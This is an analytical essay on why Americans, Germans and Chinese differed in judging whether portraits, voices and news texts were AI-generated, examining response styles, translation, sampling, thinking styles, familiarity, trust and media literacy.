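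East Asians are usually expected to choose the midpoint more often than Westerners. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, analysed the answers of 5,162 high-school students to 57 questions on seven-point scales. On average, the students chose the midpoint for 17.0 questions in Japan, 15.0 in Taiwan, 12.7 in Canada and 11.7 in the USA. American students also used the ends of the scale more than the other three groups.

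These habits hardly changed the comparisons between East Asians and Americans, whose real differences were mostly large. Taiwanese and American averages differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions, and still on 44 after Chen and colleagues deleted the midpoint answers and reduced the scale to two points. Response styles can distort comparisons most when the true difference is small. Between Canadians and Americans, who were more alike, the number of significant differences dropped from 27 to 16.

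The evidence closest to the three countries comes from *Response Categories and Potential Cultural Bias* (Si and Cullen, 1998), which compared managers from China, Japan and Hong Kong with managers from the USA, Germany and the UK. The two groups differed in how often they chose the midpoint. A scale with an even number of options, which has no midpoint, made the Asian managers' answers less central and more varied. However, *Examining Midpoint Response Style among Korean Americans* (Che and Lee) notes that although many researchers suspect Korean, Chinese and Japanese people have a habit of choosing the midpoint, few have demonstrated it.

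### Could "unsure" explain the portrait gap?

The 2022 test counted "unsure" as not human. Frank and colleagues' published accuracies fit the same rule, under which "unsure" is correct for a generated face and wrong for a real one.

Now imagine two populations that see the same faces in exactly the same way. Whenever people in either population choose a side, 75 out of 100 answers lean towards "human". People in the first population choose "unsure" for 5% of their answers, and people in the second choose it for 20%. The measured rates of "human" answers are then

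0.95 × 75% = 71% and 0.80 × 75% = 60%.

The 2022 rates for real portraits were 74% in the USA and 61% in China. If the imaginary populations answered this way for both real and generated faces, their response tendencies would be 0.56 and 0.25. The gap would be 0.31 even though neither population sees a difference between the faces, compared with the measured American–Chinese gap of 0.43. Both populations would have a d′ of zero, so this habit mainly distorts measured response tendency, not measured skill.

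The example shows only that midpoint use could explain the gap. To produce the whole gap, the habit would have to be stronger than the one Chen and colleagues found. If Americans chose "unsure" for 5% of portraits and both populations otherwise answered alike, Chinese participants would have to choose it for about 22% of the real portraits and 25% of the generated ones. The Taiwanese and American students differed by only 6 percentage points in midpoint use, which would account for roughly a third of the portrait gap. Still, those were teenagers answering questions about school and daily life, and adults may well say "unsure" more often when judging difficult images.

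The apparent bunching of Chinese ratings in the published figures is not evidence for the midpoint explanation. For generated news texts, Frank and colleagues report an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.27 in China, against a standard deviation of 1.75 in the USA. But whole-number ratings that average 0.49 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5, so the Chinese figure cannot describe individual ratings.

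Somebody with the original ratings could settle whether the scale caused the gap by dropping every "unsure" and recalculating the share of "human" answers among the rest. If the American and Chinese shares were almost equal, the gap would be a product of the scale. If the American share were still well ahead, Americans really did lean more towards "human". A new survey could instead remove the 0 midpoint and force a choice. The two methods should agree, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which deleting midpoint answers gave the same results as never offering a midpoint. Some researchers in China already avoid the midpoint. *The Effect of Implicit–Explicit Followership Congruence on Benevolent Leadership*, for example, used six-point scales in a survey of family firms.

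Even a clear result would not show why people chose "unsure". They may have chosen it out of habit, or they may have had real doubts about a particular face, and a regulator would want to know about those doubts. The same participants also answered questions about trust, media literacy and ways of thinking on five- and seven-point scales. If Chinese participants often chose the midpoint there too, habit would be the more likely reason.

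### Translation and shared items

Frank and colleagues wrote the English and German versions of their questionnaire, and their university's department of East Asian studies produced the Chinese one. Native speakers then translated some of the questions back into the original language so that the researchers could compare them with the originals.

Back-translation catches gross errors but can miss phrases that people in different countries understand differently. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a survey on national pride that reached metric but not scalar invariance across Germany, Great Britain, Mexico, Spain and the USA. One question asked about pride in the country's social security system. Researchers asked people what they had been thinking of and found that many Mexicans had taken the question to be about crime and public safety, while Americans mostly thought of retirement benefits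 and Germans of many kinds of benefit. A back-translator would probably have translated the Mexican wording as "social security", so the check would not have revealed the problem.

Survey methodologists now prefer TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretest and documentation). Two translators work independently, then agree on a version with a reviewer, and an adjudicator makes the final decisions. The researchers test the translation on members of the target population and document the wording choices, so that others can trace a failed invariance test to a particular phrase. They can also add *web probes*, which are open questions in the survey such as "Why did you choose this answer?" Researchers studying AI-generated media would want to know what "unsure" and "definitely non-human" suggest to readers in each language.

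The form of a question can also make answers hard to compare. Many questionnaires include reversed items, for which agreement means a low score, to catch people who agree with everything. *The Japanese version of the Material Values Scale* describes a study in which Americans answered the ordinary and reversed items consistently, but people in Asian countries, answering translated versions, did not. Averaging the two kinds of item would give a meaningful score for the Americans but not for the others.

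Frank and colleagues give little evidence that the questionnaires in their 2022 survey work in all three countries. The study they cite for their scale of holistic thinking validated it in Spain and the USA, and the one they cite for media literacy developed its scale for university students.

Comparing countries also requires common items, and even partial invariance needs at least two. In the 2022 survey, only the portraits were common to all three countries, but 32 portraits are enough for a useful check, because researchers could compare the American–Chinese gap face by face. A similar gap for every face would suggest a general leaning or habit, while a gap only for, say, the eight East Asian faces would point more to familiarity with those faces. Future studies of speech could include some shared recordings in a language that none of the participants speaks, alongside recordings in their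 own languages.

### Who was in the panels

The three samples also differed in age and education, because older and less educated people are hard to recruit through online panels. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they missed their quotas, especially in China.

| | USA | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 21.3% | 21.2% | 41.6% |
| Aged 65 or over | 26.0% | 26.2% | 2.5% |
| High level of education | 54.3% | 31.7% | 66.7% |

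Differences like these can be mistaken for differences between countries. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports that Americans over 65 and less educated Americans tend to agree more with statements on rating scales. This habit may not affect answers about the portraits, because choosing "human" is not quite the same as agreeing with a statement.

The shortage of older Chinese participants is unlikely to explain the portrait gap by itself. The share of over-65s was 23.5 percentage points higher in the American sample. If people of the same age answered alike in both countries, over-65s would have to call real portraits human about 56 percentage points more often than younger people to produce the 13-point gap. Age and education may still have contributed, and we can learn very little from this sample about how older Chinese people judge generated media.

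Researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting each answer more or less heavily until the sample matches the population. Only 23 Chinese participants were 65 or over, about eight for each medium. If that age group made up 15% of the population, each of them would have to count six times, and 15% of the Chinese result for images would depend on about eight people. Weighting also can't correct for other differences between panel members and people of the same age and education, such as panel members being more comfortable online. Frank and colleagues reply that people who spend time online are the ones likely to encounter generated media, which is a fair defence if the aim is to describe internet users rather than whole countries.

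### Anchoring the scale

Better samples would not stop people from using a scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposes measuring the difference directly with *anchoring vignettes*. People rate themselves and then several fictional characters on the same scale. Everyone rates the same characters, so differences in those ratings must come from how people use the scale.

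One set of vignettes concerned how much say a person has in getting the government to act. Moses has no clean drinking water, cannot vote and "suffers in silence". Jane has a vote but thinks it futile, and Alison and her neighbours are about to vote out their representative over the water supply. The researcher recodes a person's own rating by its position among these three:

- 1 if it is below the rating she gave Moses,
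- 2 if equal to it,
- 3 if between Moses and Jane, and so on up to 7 if above Alison.

With J characters, the new scale has 2J + 1 positions.

King and colleagues used five such characters with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party. On the ordinary scale, the Chinese participants reported more say in government than the Mexicans. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese participants had placed themselves below the character Moses. There is no objective measure of political say to confirm this, but there is one for eyesight. Self-ratings showed no difference in eyesight between China and Slovakia, while an eye chart showed that the Chinese participants saw considerably worse. Correcting the self-ratings with vignettes moved them towards the eye chart's result.

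In *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, Zhou (2024) used vignettes to study political trust in five countries, including China and the USA. People in authoritarian countries tended to use lower standards, so the same reported trust could reflect a less favourable view there. Zhou attributes the lower standards to fast economic growth more than to authoritarian rule, based largely on a comparison of Beijing and Taipei. Vignettes do not address the possibility that people are cautious in what they tell a survey about their government.

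The method depends on two assumptions. Respondents must rate the characters and themselves by the same standard, which fails if someone holds herself to a stricter one. All respondents must also understand each character's situation in the same way. Other statistical corrections have their own assumptions, and Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting how much the results depend on the choice.

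For generated portraits, the anchors could be pictures instead of stories. Participants would also rate a few images of obvious origin, such as a plain passport photograph and a crude computer-drawn face. If Americans gave the passport photograph +3 and Chinese participants gave it +1, researchers would know that a +1 on a difficult face reflects more confidence from a Chinese participant than from an American. For media literacy, the vignettes could describe characters who check a picture's source to different degrees. Approval of AI in the news would be harder to anchor, because a story about "an editor" might make a German think of public television and a Chinese reader think of the state broadcaster. The vignette would have to specify who runs the newsroom, and people in the three countries might still disagree about what that implies.

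## Whether culture explains the differences

Culture is the obvious candidate to explain any gap between American and Chinese ratings that remains after researchers correct for how people use the scale. Psychologists have offered three explanations that might apply: East Asians and Westerners may think differently, people may judge the faces of their own ethnic group better, and people may judge their own language and local news better.

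### Analytic and holistic thinking

In *Culture and Systems of Thought*, Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) argued that East Asians think *holistically*, attending to the whole scene, explaining events by their context and making relatively little use of categories and formal logic. They argued that Westerners think *analytically*, focusing on an object, putting it in a category and applying rules to it. In an early experiment by Masuda and Nisbett, Japanese participants describing underwater scenes gave 60% more information about the background than Americans did.

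Chua, Boland and Nisbett (2005), in *Cultural variation in eye movements during scene perception*, tested whether the difference begins with where people look. They tracked the eyes of 21 American and 24 Chinese graduate students at the University of Michigan. The students saw 36 pictures, each showing a single animal or object in front of a complex background. They looked at each picture for three seconds and said how much they liked it. The Americans looked at the object 118 milliseconds sooner on average, and the Chinese students looked at the background more often. In a surprise memory test afterwards, the Chinese students were less likely to recognise the objects that appeared on new backgrounds.

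Chua and colleagues concluded that differences in attention probably cause the differences in memory, but their data barely support this. They calculated 18 correlations between eye movements and the effect of a new background on memory, and only two came close to significance.

The memory result also has the weakness that Anna and Ben illustrated. In *Not so different after all?*, Weigl, Shao and colleagues (2023) point out that most such studies counted how often people recognised an old object but not how often they wrongly "recognised" a new one, so cautious answering could look like poor memory. They tested 25 German and 32 Chinese students with a measure that corrects for this. Both groups remembered objects better on the original background, and the benefit did not differ between them. However, the samples were only large enough to detect fairly large differences, and the objects did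 not belong in their scenes (a violin in a train, for example), so a smaller difference might still exist for natural scenes.

Larger studies of simpler tasks have not found the expected pattern either. Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017), in *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, repeated three well-known tasks with more participants than the original studies. They preregistered their plans before collecting data and found little evidence of consistent differences between American students and Asian students living in the USA. Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries*, gave tasks with simple figures, such as large shapes made of small ones, to 993 students from countries including Germany and Taiwan. Performance differed between countries, but not in the way the theory predicts. According to the University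 of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026), the Filipino students' results closely resembled those of the Slovaks.

The theory fits the eye-movement evidence better. *Cross-cultural similarities and differences in perception of tasks of varying complexity* (Čeněk, 2025) brings together eight studies with more than 4,000 participants. When people viewed complex scenes, the East Asian samples paid more attention to the background than several of the others. But a person's results on the simple figures did not reliably predict where they looked, so "holistic" does not seem to describe one general style of thinking. The differences also do not follow national borders. *Exploring cross-cultural variations in visual attention patterns inside and outside national borders*, a virtual-reality experiment with 242 people, reports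 that Taiwanese participants stood out most, but that people from eastern Turkey also looked at scenes more holistically than people from western Turkey.

Frank and colleagues had reason to expect thinking styles to matter for generated media, because earlier research had linked analytic thinking to lower belief in fake news. They preregistered a prediction that Western and Asian participants would differ, but did not find this divide. On a seven-point scale of holistic thinking, Germans unexpectedly scored highest (4.97), followed by Chinese participants (4.89) and Americans (4.73).

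In 2022, Americans and Germans leaned much more strongly towards answering "human-made" on portraits than Chinese participants did, which looks like a divide between East and West. Holistic thinking, as the questionnaire measured it, can't be the reason, because the Germans scored slightly more holistic than the Chinese participants and still answered like the Americans.

The link between holistic thinking and individual answers was also tiny. More holistic people were slightly more likely to call a voice machine-made, but slightly more likely to call a text human-made. For real portraits, the estimated effect on the chance of a correct answer was −0.05. If that is a change in log-odds for each point on the holistic-thinking scale, as is usual in such models, the 0.16-point difference between China and the USA would explain only about 0.2 of the 13 percentage points between the two countries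 in how often people called real portraits human.

A better questionnaire might change the order of the countries. *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests* (2023) notes that parts of the Analysis-Holism Scale, which Frank and colleagues used, were not reliable enough. *The AHS-R* (2026) singles out the questions about change, nearly all of which are reversed items. As with the materialism questionnaire, people in Asian countries may answer such items inconsistently, which could have pulled the Chinese average towards the middle.

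Portraits are also a poor test of the theory. The generated faces had plain backgrounds, so viewers who pay attention to context had little to use. The theory is more relevant to an image like the flood picture, where a viewer who studies the background might notice that the reflections in the water do not match the station hall.

### Familiar faces

People usually find faces from other ethnic groups harder to recognise or remember than faces from their own. *The development of the own-race advantage in school-age children* describes this own-group advantage as robust across ethnic groups and several kinds of test. The usual explanation, also given in *Hyper-realistic face masks*, is that people learn to notice how the faces around them vary and remain less sensitive to other variation.

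If experience causes the advantage in recognising faces of one's own group, the advantage should depend on where people live as well as on their ethnicity. In *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, 20 East Asian and 20 white participants took memory tests for Chinese and white faces. Both groups remembered faces of their own group better, but the advantage was more than twice as large for the East Asian participants (1.29 standard deviations against 0.57). The white participants did about as well as the East Asian ones on the Chinese faces, perhaps because they all came from a very diverse city.

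Recognising a person and recognising a generated face are different tasks, but both depend on noticing small departures from what a face normally looks like. The quality of generated faces also differs between ethnic groups. Sulimani and colleagues report that participants in Nightingale and Farid's original experiment were worst at classifying white faces. Nightingale and Farid suspected that StyleGAN2 produced more realistic white faces because it was trained mostly on photographs of white people.

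The viewer's familiarity and the generator's training can therefore work together or against each other:

| Viewer | White faces | East Asian faces |
|---|---|---|
| White | Familiar, but more realistic fakes | Unfamiliar, but less realistic fakes |
| East Asian | Unfamiliar, and more realistic fakes | Familiar, and less realistic fakes |

For white viewers, the two effects work against each other, so these viewers' accuracy might differ little between the two kinds of face. East Asian viewers should do clearly worse on white faces.

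The results of a small Taiwanese experiment fit this only loosely. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Face Recognition Ability Is Linked to Objective Face Memory*, showed 32 young adults 96 faces from Nightingale and Farid's collection, half of them AI-generated. They excluded anyone who had lived for more than three months in a mostly white country. Accuracy was 55.0% for South Asian faces, 53.3% for East Asian faces, 50.4% for Black faces and 47.3% for white faces.

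Only the difference between South Asian and white faces was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues describe an advantage for "broadly defined Asian faces", but young Taiwanese adults may not see more South Asian faces than white ones, at least on screens. The generator's training explains the low score for white faces just as well. Under both explanations, East Asian viewers would do worst on white faces, so an experiment with only Taiwanese participants cannot show which is right. To test that, white participants would have to judge the same faces.

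The experiment also helps test whether Chinese participants in 2022 leaned less towards "human-made" because they often chose "unsure". Wang and colleagues offered only "real" and "synthetic" as answers. Their participants recognised 55.4% of the real faces and 47.5% of the generated ones, a response tendency of 0.10. If the "unsure" option alone had hidden a strong leaning towards "human-made", removing it should have produced a figure closer to the American 0.71. This is weak evidence, because the participants were few, young and Taiwanese, and had just watched a video about how AI generates realistic faces, which may have made them more suspicious.

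The own-group advantage, whatever its size, is unlikely to have produced the national differences in the 2022 survey. Frank and colleagues chose equal numbers of Black, white, East Asian and South Asian faces, so a white German and a Chinese participant each saw eight faces from their own group and 24 from others. An advantage of 8 percentage points on own-group faces would raise both people's overall accuracy by 2 points. The two countries would differ in which faces they judged well, but not in their average accuracy. The published tables pool all 32 faces, so they would not show any such pattern.

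### Familiar voices and familiar news

People usually recognise a speaker more reliably in their native language than in a foreign one, because they know which features of the speech belong to the language and which to the person. Similarly, a German listener might miss an unnatural rhythm in a generated Chinese voice that a Chinese listener would notice. This effect could not have caused the differences in 2022, because participants in each country heard only their national language.

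The language of a recording may have little effect on detection when listeners understand it. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) reports a detection experiment in English and Mandarin with 529 people. Listeners correctly identified 73% of the generated voices, and the rate did not differ between the two languages. In the survey by Frank and colleagues, American and Chinese listeners were also almost equally poor at telling generated voices from human ones.

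Familiarity with the speaker may matter more. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested participants on cloned voices of people they did not know, and it cautions that a clone that fools strangers may not convince the speaker's friends or partner.

Readers of a news story may know the places and people involved. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, tested this with 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries, including Germany, Brazil and Zimbabwe. Everyone read ten true articles about South Africa and ten false versions that GPT-4o made from them, for example by inventing a personal motive for a police commissioner's accusations. Participants rated each article from 1 ("definitely fake news") to 5 ("definitely true news"). The score was the average distance from the ideal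 answer (5 for a true article, 1 for a false one) as a percentage of the maximum possible distance, so lower is better.

| | True articles | False articles | All articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 40% | 62% | 51% |
| Others | 52% | 55% | 53% |

Local knowledge seems to have made almost no difference overall. Both groups scored slightly below the 50% that someone would get by answering 3 every time.

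Converting the distances back into average ratings gives 3.41 for true articles and 3.49 for false ones among South Africans, and 2.92 and 3.19 among the others. Both groups believed the false articles slightly more than the true ones. South Africans rated both kinds higher, which made them more accurate on the true articles and less accurate on the false ones. This is mostly a difference in leaning, like the one between American and Chinese participants judging portraits. South Africans confused true and false articles a little less, rating the false ones 0.08 points higher instead of 0.27, but with only 33 people in the other group, that could easily be chance.

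Schlippe and colleagues attribute the pattern to South Africans' higher trust in news. But their measure of trust is the average rating of all 20 articles, so it restates the pattern and doesn't explain it. The experiment also tests belief more than AI detection, because every false article was AI-generated and every true one came from a news outlet.

Participants' reasons for their judgements suggest why local knowledge helped so little. South Africans cited personal knowledge of the topic equally often for correct and incorrect judgements (15.5% each). GPT-4o had kept the real names and events but changed the story around them, so a reader who recognised the commissioner's name could easily have taken it as a sign that the article was true. People from other countries relied more on the quality of the writing, which they cited more often when they were wrong (26.9%) than when they were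 right (22.1%).

### Nations and groups

Thinking styles and familiarity would produce different patterns of results. If East Asians judge pictures more holistically, Chinese participants should differ from Americans and Germans whatever country the pictures come from. If familiarity explains the differences, each group should do best on material from its own country.

Suppose that people everywhere get 60% right on material from their own country and 52% right on material from elsewhere. If Americans, Germans and Chinese each judge material from their own country, as they did with voices and news in the study by Frank and colleagues, all three groups score 60%. If they all judge American material, Americans score 60% and the others 52%, which looks like a national difference in skill. To separate skill from the advantage of judging material from one's own country, all three groups would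 have to judge the same mixture of American, German and Chinese items.

Only the theory of analytic and holistic thinking predicts a lasting difference between the three nations, and it doesn't explain the difference found in 2022. The two kinds of familiarity are more plausible influences on detection, though there is little direct evidence for either. They would create differences within every country. For example, a Chinese student in Munich and her German neighbour live under the same labelling law but know different faces, languages and news. If familiarity does help detection, a label on a generated video of a Chinese official would be more useful to the neighbour than to the student.

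## Trust and media literacy as explanations

Thinking styles and familiarity do not explain why Americans in 2022 called portraits and voices human-made much more often than Chinese participants did. Two other possible explanations are that Americans are more trusting, or less used to questioning what they see and hear. Frank and colleagues used questionnaires to measure trust and media literacy after the detection task. Chinese participants had the highest average on both, so greater trust in other people can't explain the Americans' answers. Lower media literacy remains a possible cause until one compares people within the same country.

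### Four kinds of trust

"Trust" can mean several things when a reader looks at the flood picture. If she has *generalised trust*, the belief that most people can be trusted, she will assume that an editor she has never met is not trying to trick her. If she trusts the *government*, she will probably believe an official statement about the flood or a label that the law requires. If she trusts the *news media*, she will believe the caption. *Trust in AI* is trust in the system itself, such as relying on an image generator to draw the station hall accurately.

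A reader can have any of these without the others, but definitions often fail to separate them. Frank and colleagues describe general trust as trust towards "public institutions or out-group members", but the average they report comes from a questionnaire about people in general.

### What recent surveys found

The public-relations firm Edelman (2026) asked about 1,200 people in each of 28 countries, including the USA, Germany and mainland China, how far they trust institutions "to do what is right". Edelman counts people as trusting if they choose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale, so the midpoint counts as not trusting. The interviews took place in October and November 2025, and the margin of error for a country is between 3.3 and 3.7 points (Edelman, *Trust Amid Insularity*, German edition, 2026). Edelman runs the survey itself, and much of the report is advice to companies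 on how to earn trust.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of trust in AI, with a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne paid for the study, and the university's researchers carried it out independently. The fieldwork began in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), so the figures are now about two years old.

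The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 covers 48 countries but not mainland China. Its German figure comes from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026), and its American figure comes from Barrett Media's *NBC News, ABC News Most Trusted U.S. TV News Brands* (2026).

| Share of people who | USA | Germany | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
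| Trust the government to do what is right | 39% | 42% | 86% | Edelman |
| Trust the media to do what is right | 44% | 46% | 81% | Edelman |
| Generally trust the news | 25% | 46% | Not surveyed | Leibniz Institute for Media Research; Barrett Media |
| Are willing to trust AI systems | 41% | 32% | 68% | Gillespie and colleagues |

In one survey, Americans and Germans trusted "the media" about equally, but in another, their trust in "the news" differed by 21 points. The surveys were only a few months apart, so the discrepancy probably comes from their questions and samples. The two surveys therefore lead to different conclusions about whether Germans trust a captioned news picture more than Americans do.

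Chinese participants were the most willing to trust AI, but that does not mean they believe what AI-made media show. Gillespie and colleagues measured trust by asking whether people would rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG's summary of the Chinese results, reports that 68% were willing to trust AI, yet 70% were unsure whether they could trust online content because AI might have made it. News reports can blur this distinction. Euro Security's *Used but not trusted*, for example, presents Germany's 32% trust figure as the share who believe AI-generated information.

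The Chinese sample was also more urban than the country's population, and 76% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 56% in the USA and 31% in Germany. The pattern across countries did not change when Gillespie and colleagues held age and education constant.

National averages also hide large differences in trust between rich and poor. Edelman averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations into one index. The USA and Germany have similar overall scores, 47 and 44, but the gap between the highest-earning and lowest-earning quarters is 29 points in the USA (62 against 33), compared with 18 in Germany and 12 in China.

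None of these figures measures generalised trust, meaning trust in most people. On Edelman's closest question, 81% of Germans and 70% of Americans said they hesitate or refuse to trust somebody with different values, information sources, approaches to social problems or background (Edelman, 2026). That question is narrower, and Germans and Americans had almost the same average on generalised trust in 2022 (3.42 and 3.44).

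### Whether Chinese participants hide criticism

Edelman asked people in China whether they trust the government, but not how well the government bridges social divisions or where they lean politically. The answers it did collect may also not be frank, since someone who fears that the authorities might see her answers has good reason to say that she trusts them.

Researchers try to get round this fear with a *list experiment*. They divide the participants at random into two groups. One group sees, for example, three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and reports only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Nobody says which statements are true, so a researcher can't normally tell what any one person thinks of the government. Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless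 statements equally often, and any difference in the average count must come from the sensitive statement:

estimated support = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it.

If the averages are 2.1 and 1.4, estimated support is 0.7, or 70%.

The method doesn't protect a person who reports zero on the longer list, because that answer reveals that she does not support the government. The harmless statements must therefore include one that is true of nearly everybody. The method is also less precise than asking directly. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the counts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 points if the researcher asked all 2,000 people directly.

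*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, reports that more than 90% of participants supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares several studies. Wenfang Tang added a list experiment to the World Values Survey for 2013 and found trust in the national government only 4 points lower than with direct questions. Later studies with more advanced methods estimated trust in national leaders at 62%, support for the central government at 77% and support for local government at 67%. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) ran four list experiments in a web survey for *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, and Hickel gives their estimate of confidence in the national government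 as 66%. These estimates differ partly because the studies asked about different things.

It is harder to say how much of the drop is due to fear. Carter, Carter and Schick regard their estimate as an upper bound on support, and people who are still afraid could add one to their count to be safe. But careless answers can make the estimate too low. If true support were 90% and 22% of people entered the same number whatever the list contained, those people would add nothing to the difference between the groups, and the estimate would fall to 70% without anybody hiding anything. If careless people instead picked a number at random, half of all participants would have to be careless to produce the same fall, which is much less likely.

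Apart from fear, some Chinese participants may give insincere answers because they treat a survey as a test with right and wrong answers, a concern described in China Leadership Monitor. A list experiment would not correct for this, because someone who thinks that supporting the government is the right answer can include that statement in their count even when their answer is private. The habit could also affect answers to nonpolitical questions, since "most people are trustworthy" sounds like a right answer.

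Hidden criticism could account for much of China's lead in institutional trust, but probably not all of it. Carter, Carter and Schick found a drop of at least 20 points and at most a little over 40. Subtracting 20 to 40 points from Edelman's figure for the Chinese government leaves 46% to 66%, still above the 39% in the USA and the 42% in Germany. Subtracting the same amount from the figure for the Chinese media leaves 41% to 61%, so China's lead over the USA (44%) and Germany (46%) could disappear. This is only a rough check, because the experiments tested support for the Party and its policies, and people may be more or less guarded about the media.

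### People who trust and countries that trust

Generalised trust is less politically sensitive. As one would expect, people with higher generalised trust in the 2022 survey were more likely to answer "human" in all three media, so they were better at recognising human-made items and worse at catching generated ones. Frank and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which more trusting people were more likely to accept friend requests from machine-generated LinkedIn profiles.

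The effect Frank and colleagues found was small. For portraits, one standard deviation of trust, which is about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, had an effect of 0.11 in log-odds in each direction. An average American called about 74 of 100 real portraits human, and an American one standard deviation more trusting would have called about 76 human.

Average generalised trust was 0.37 points higher in the Chinese group than in the American group, or about half a standard deviation. Yet the Chinese group called real portraits human 13 percentage points less often than the Americans did, and real voices 16 points less often. If trust worked between countries as it does between people, the Chinese group should have called real portraits human about 1 point more often, and real voices 1 to 2 points more often.

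Both results can be true because they compare different things. The statistical model gives each country its own starting level and then estimates the effect of trust by comparing people in the same country. Using rounded figures, we can draw a line for each country, with trust along the bottom and the share of "human" answers up the side:

- The American line passes through 74% at the American average of 3.44 and rises by about 3 percentage points for each extra point of trust.
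- The Chinese line passes through 61% at the Chinese average of 3.81 and rises at a similar rate.

In the data on individuals, more trusting people are less suspicious of portraits. Someone who had only the two national averages would conclude the opposite, because a line through them falls by 35 percentage points for each extra point of trust.

Drawing conclusions about people from group averages in this way is called the *ecological fallacy*. The reverse inference, from people to countries, fails for the same reason. Something other than trust can raise or lower a whole country's answers. In this survey it might be the habit of choosing "unsure", the younger Chinese sample or a real difference in how people see the faces. A regulator therefore can't use a country's trust score to predict how readily its people will mistake a generated portrait for a photograph.

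Response styles may also explain part of the individual-level link between trust and answering "human". A person who tends to choose high numbers would appear both trusting and inclined to answer "human", even if she had no particular opinion of other people. Frank and colleagues do not report correcting for this.

### Media literacy as people rate it themselves

Frank and colleagues measured media literacy with the New Media Literacy Scale, in which people rate their own abilities from 1 to 5. The scale has four subscales, two about consuming media and two about "prosuming", a blend of "producing" and "consuming".

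| Subscale | Ability that people rate in themselves | USA | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional consuming | Using media technically | 3.69 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Critical consuming | Seeing media messages as subjective rather than neutral | 3.61 | 3.65 | 3.83 |
| Functional prosuming | Making media technically | 3.01 | 2.72 | 3.80 |
| Critical prosuming | Analysing critically what they have made | 2.69 | 2.17 | 3.57 |

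Chinese participants had the highest average on all four media literacy subscales. Their lead was small for consuming media but large for prosuming (making and posting it), where they scored 1.4 points higher than the Germans on the critical subscale. Age may explain some of this lead, because the Chinese sample was younger and younger people probably make and post more media.

Earlier research gave Frank and colleagues reason to expect literate people to be more sceptical. The results were mixed:

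- **Critical prosuming** went with more "human" answers in every medium. For text, people who rated themselves one standard deviation higher were better at recognising human-made articles (+0.13 in log-odds) and worse at catching generated ones (−0.10).
- **Functional consuming** had the same effect on portraits, and a stronger one (+0.22 and −0.23). For voices it went slightly the other way.
- **Critical consuming**, which is closest to the everyday idea of media literacy, went with more "human" answers for text. With portraits, people who rated themselves higher recognised fewer of the real ones and caught hardly any more of the generated ones.
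- **Functional prosuming** hardly mattered, apart from a slight advantage in catching generated portraits.

No subscale clearly helped people identify both human-made and generated items in any medium, as greater skill would. Most of the effects were changes in how readily people called an item human-made or generated.

As with trust, the relationship between media literacy and "human" answers reverses between countries and individuals. China had the highest literacy scores of the countries and the fewest "human" answers for portraits and voices, which might suggest that literacy makes people suspicious. But individuals who scored higher on critical prosuming, a component of media literacy, gave more "human" answers. This individual-level effect predicts that Chinese participants would call about 1 percentage point more of the real portraits human than Americans would.

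Self-ratings are a poor measure of skill. The questionnaire gives people no standard to judge themselves against, so a Chinese graduate may compare herself with other graduates while a German pensioner compares himself with his neighbours. Response styles also affect self-ratings. And being able to edit a video, or knowing that news reports reflect a point of view, does not enable anyone to tell which of two portraits is generated. The Germans rated themselves lowest on both kinds of prosuming but had the highest d′ for audio and text, although the poor quality of the German voices may explain the audio result.

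Self-reported AI skill has the same weakness. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 64% of people in China reported some AI training or education, compared with 28% in the USA and 20% in Germany. Chinese participants also rated their ability to use AI effectively higher (5.3 out of 7, against 4.4 in the USA and 4.0 in Germany). Yet 78% of employees in China said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, against about two in three worldwide. This shows that people can feel competent with AI and still skip a basic check. It doesn't prove that Chinese employees are less skilled, because 93% of them regularly use AI at work, against 50% in Germany, which gives them more occasions to be careless.

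### Tests with right answers, and training

The 2022 survey included one test with right answers, the Cognitive Reflection Test, which doesn't measure media skills. Each of its three puzzles has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On average, American participants solved 0.49 puzzles, German participants 1.04 and Chinese participants 1.49.

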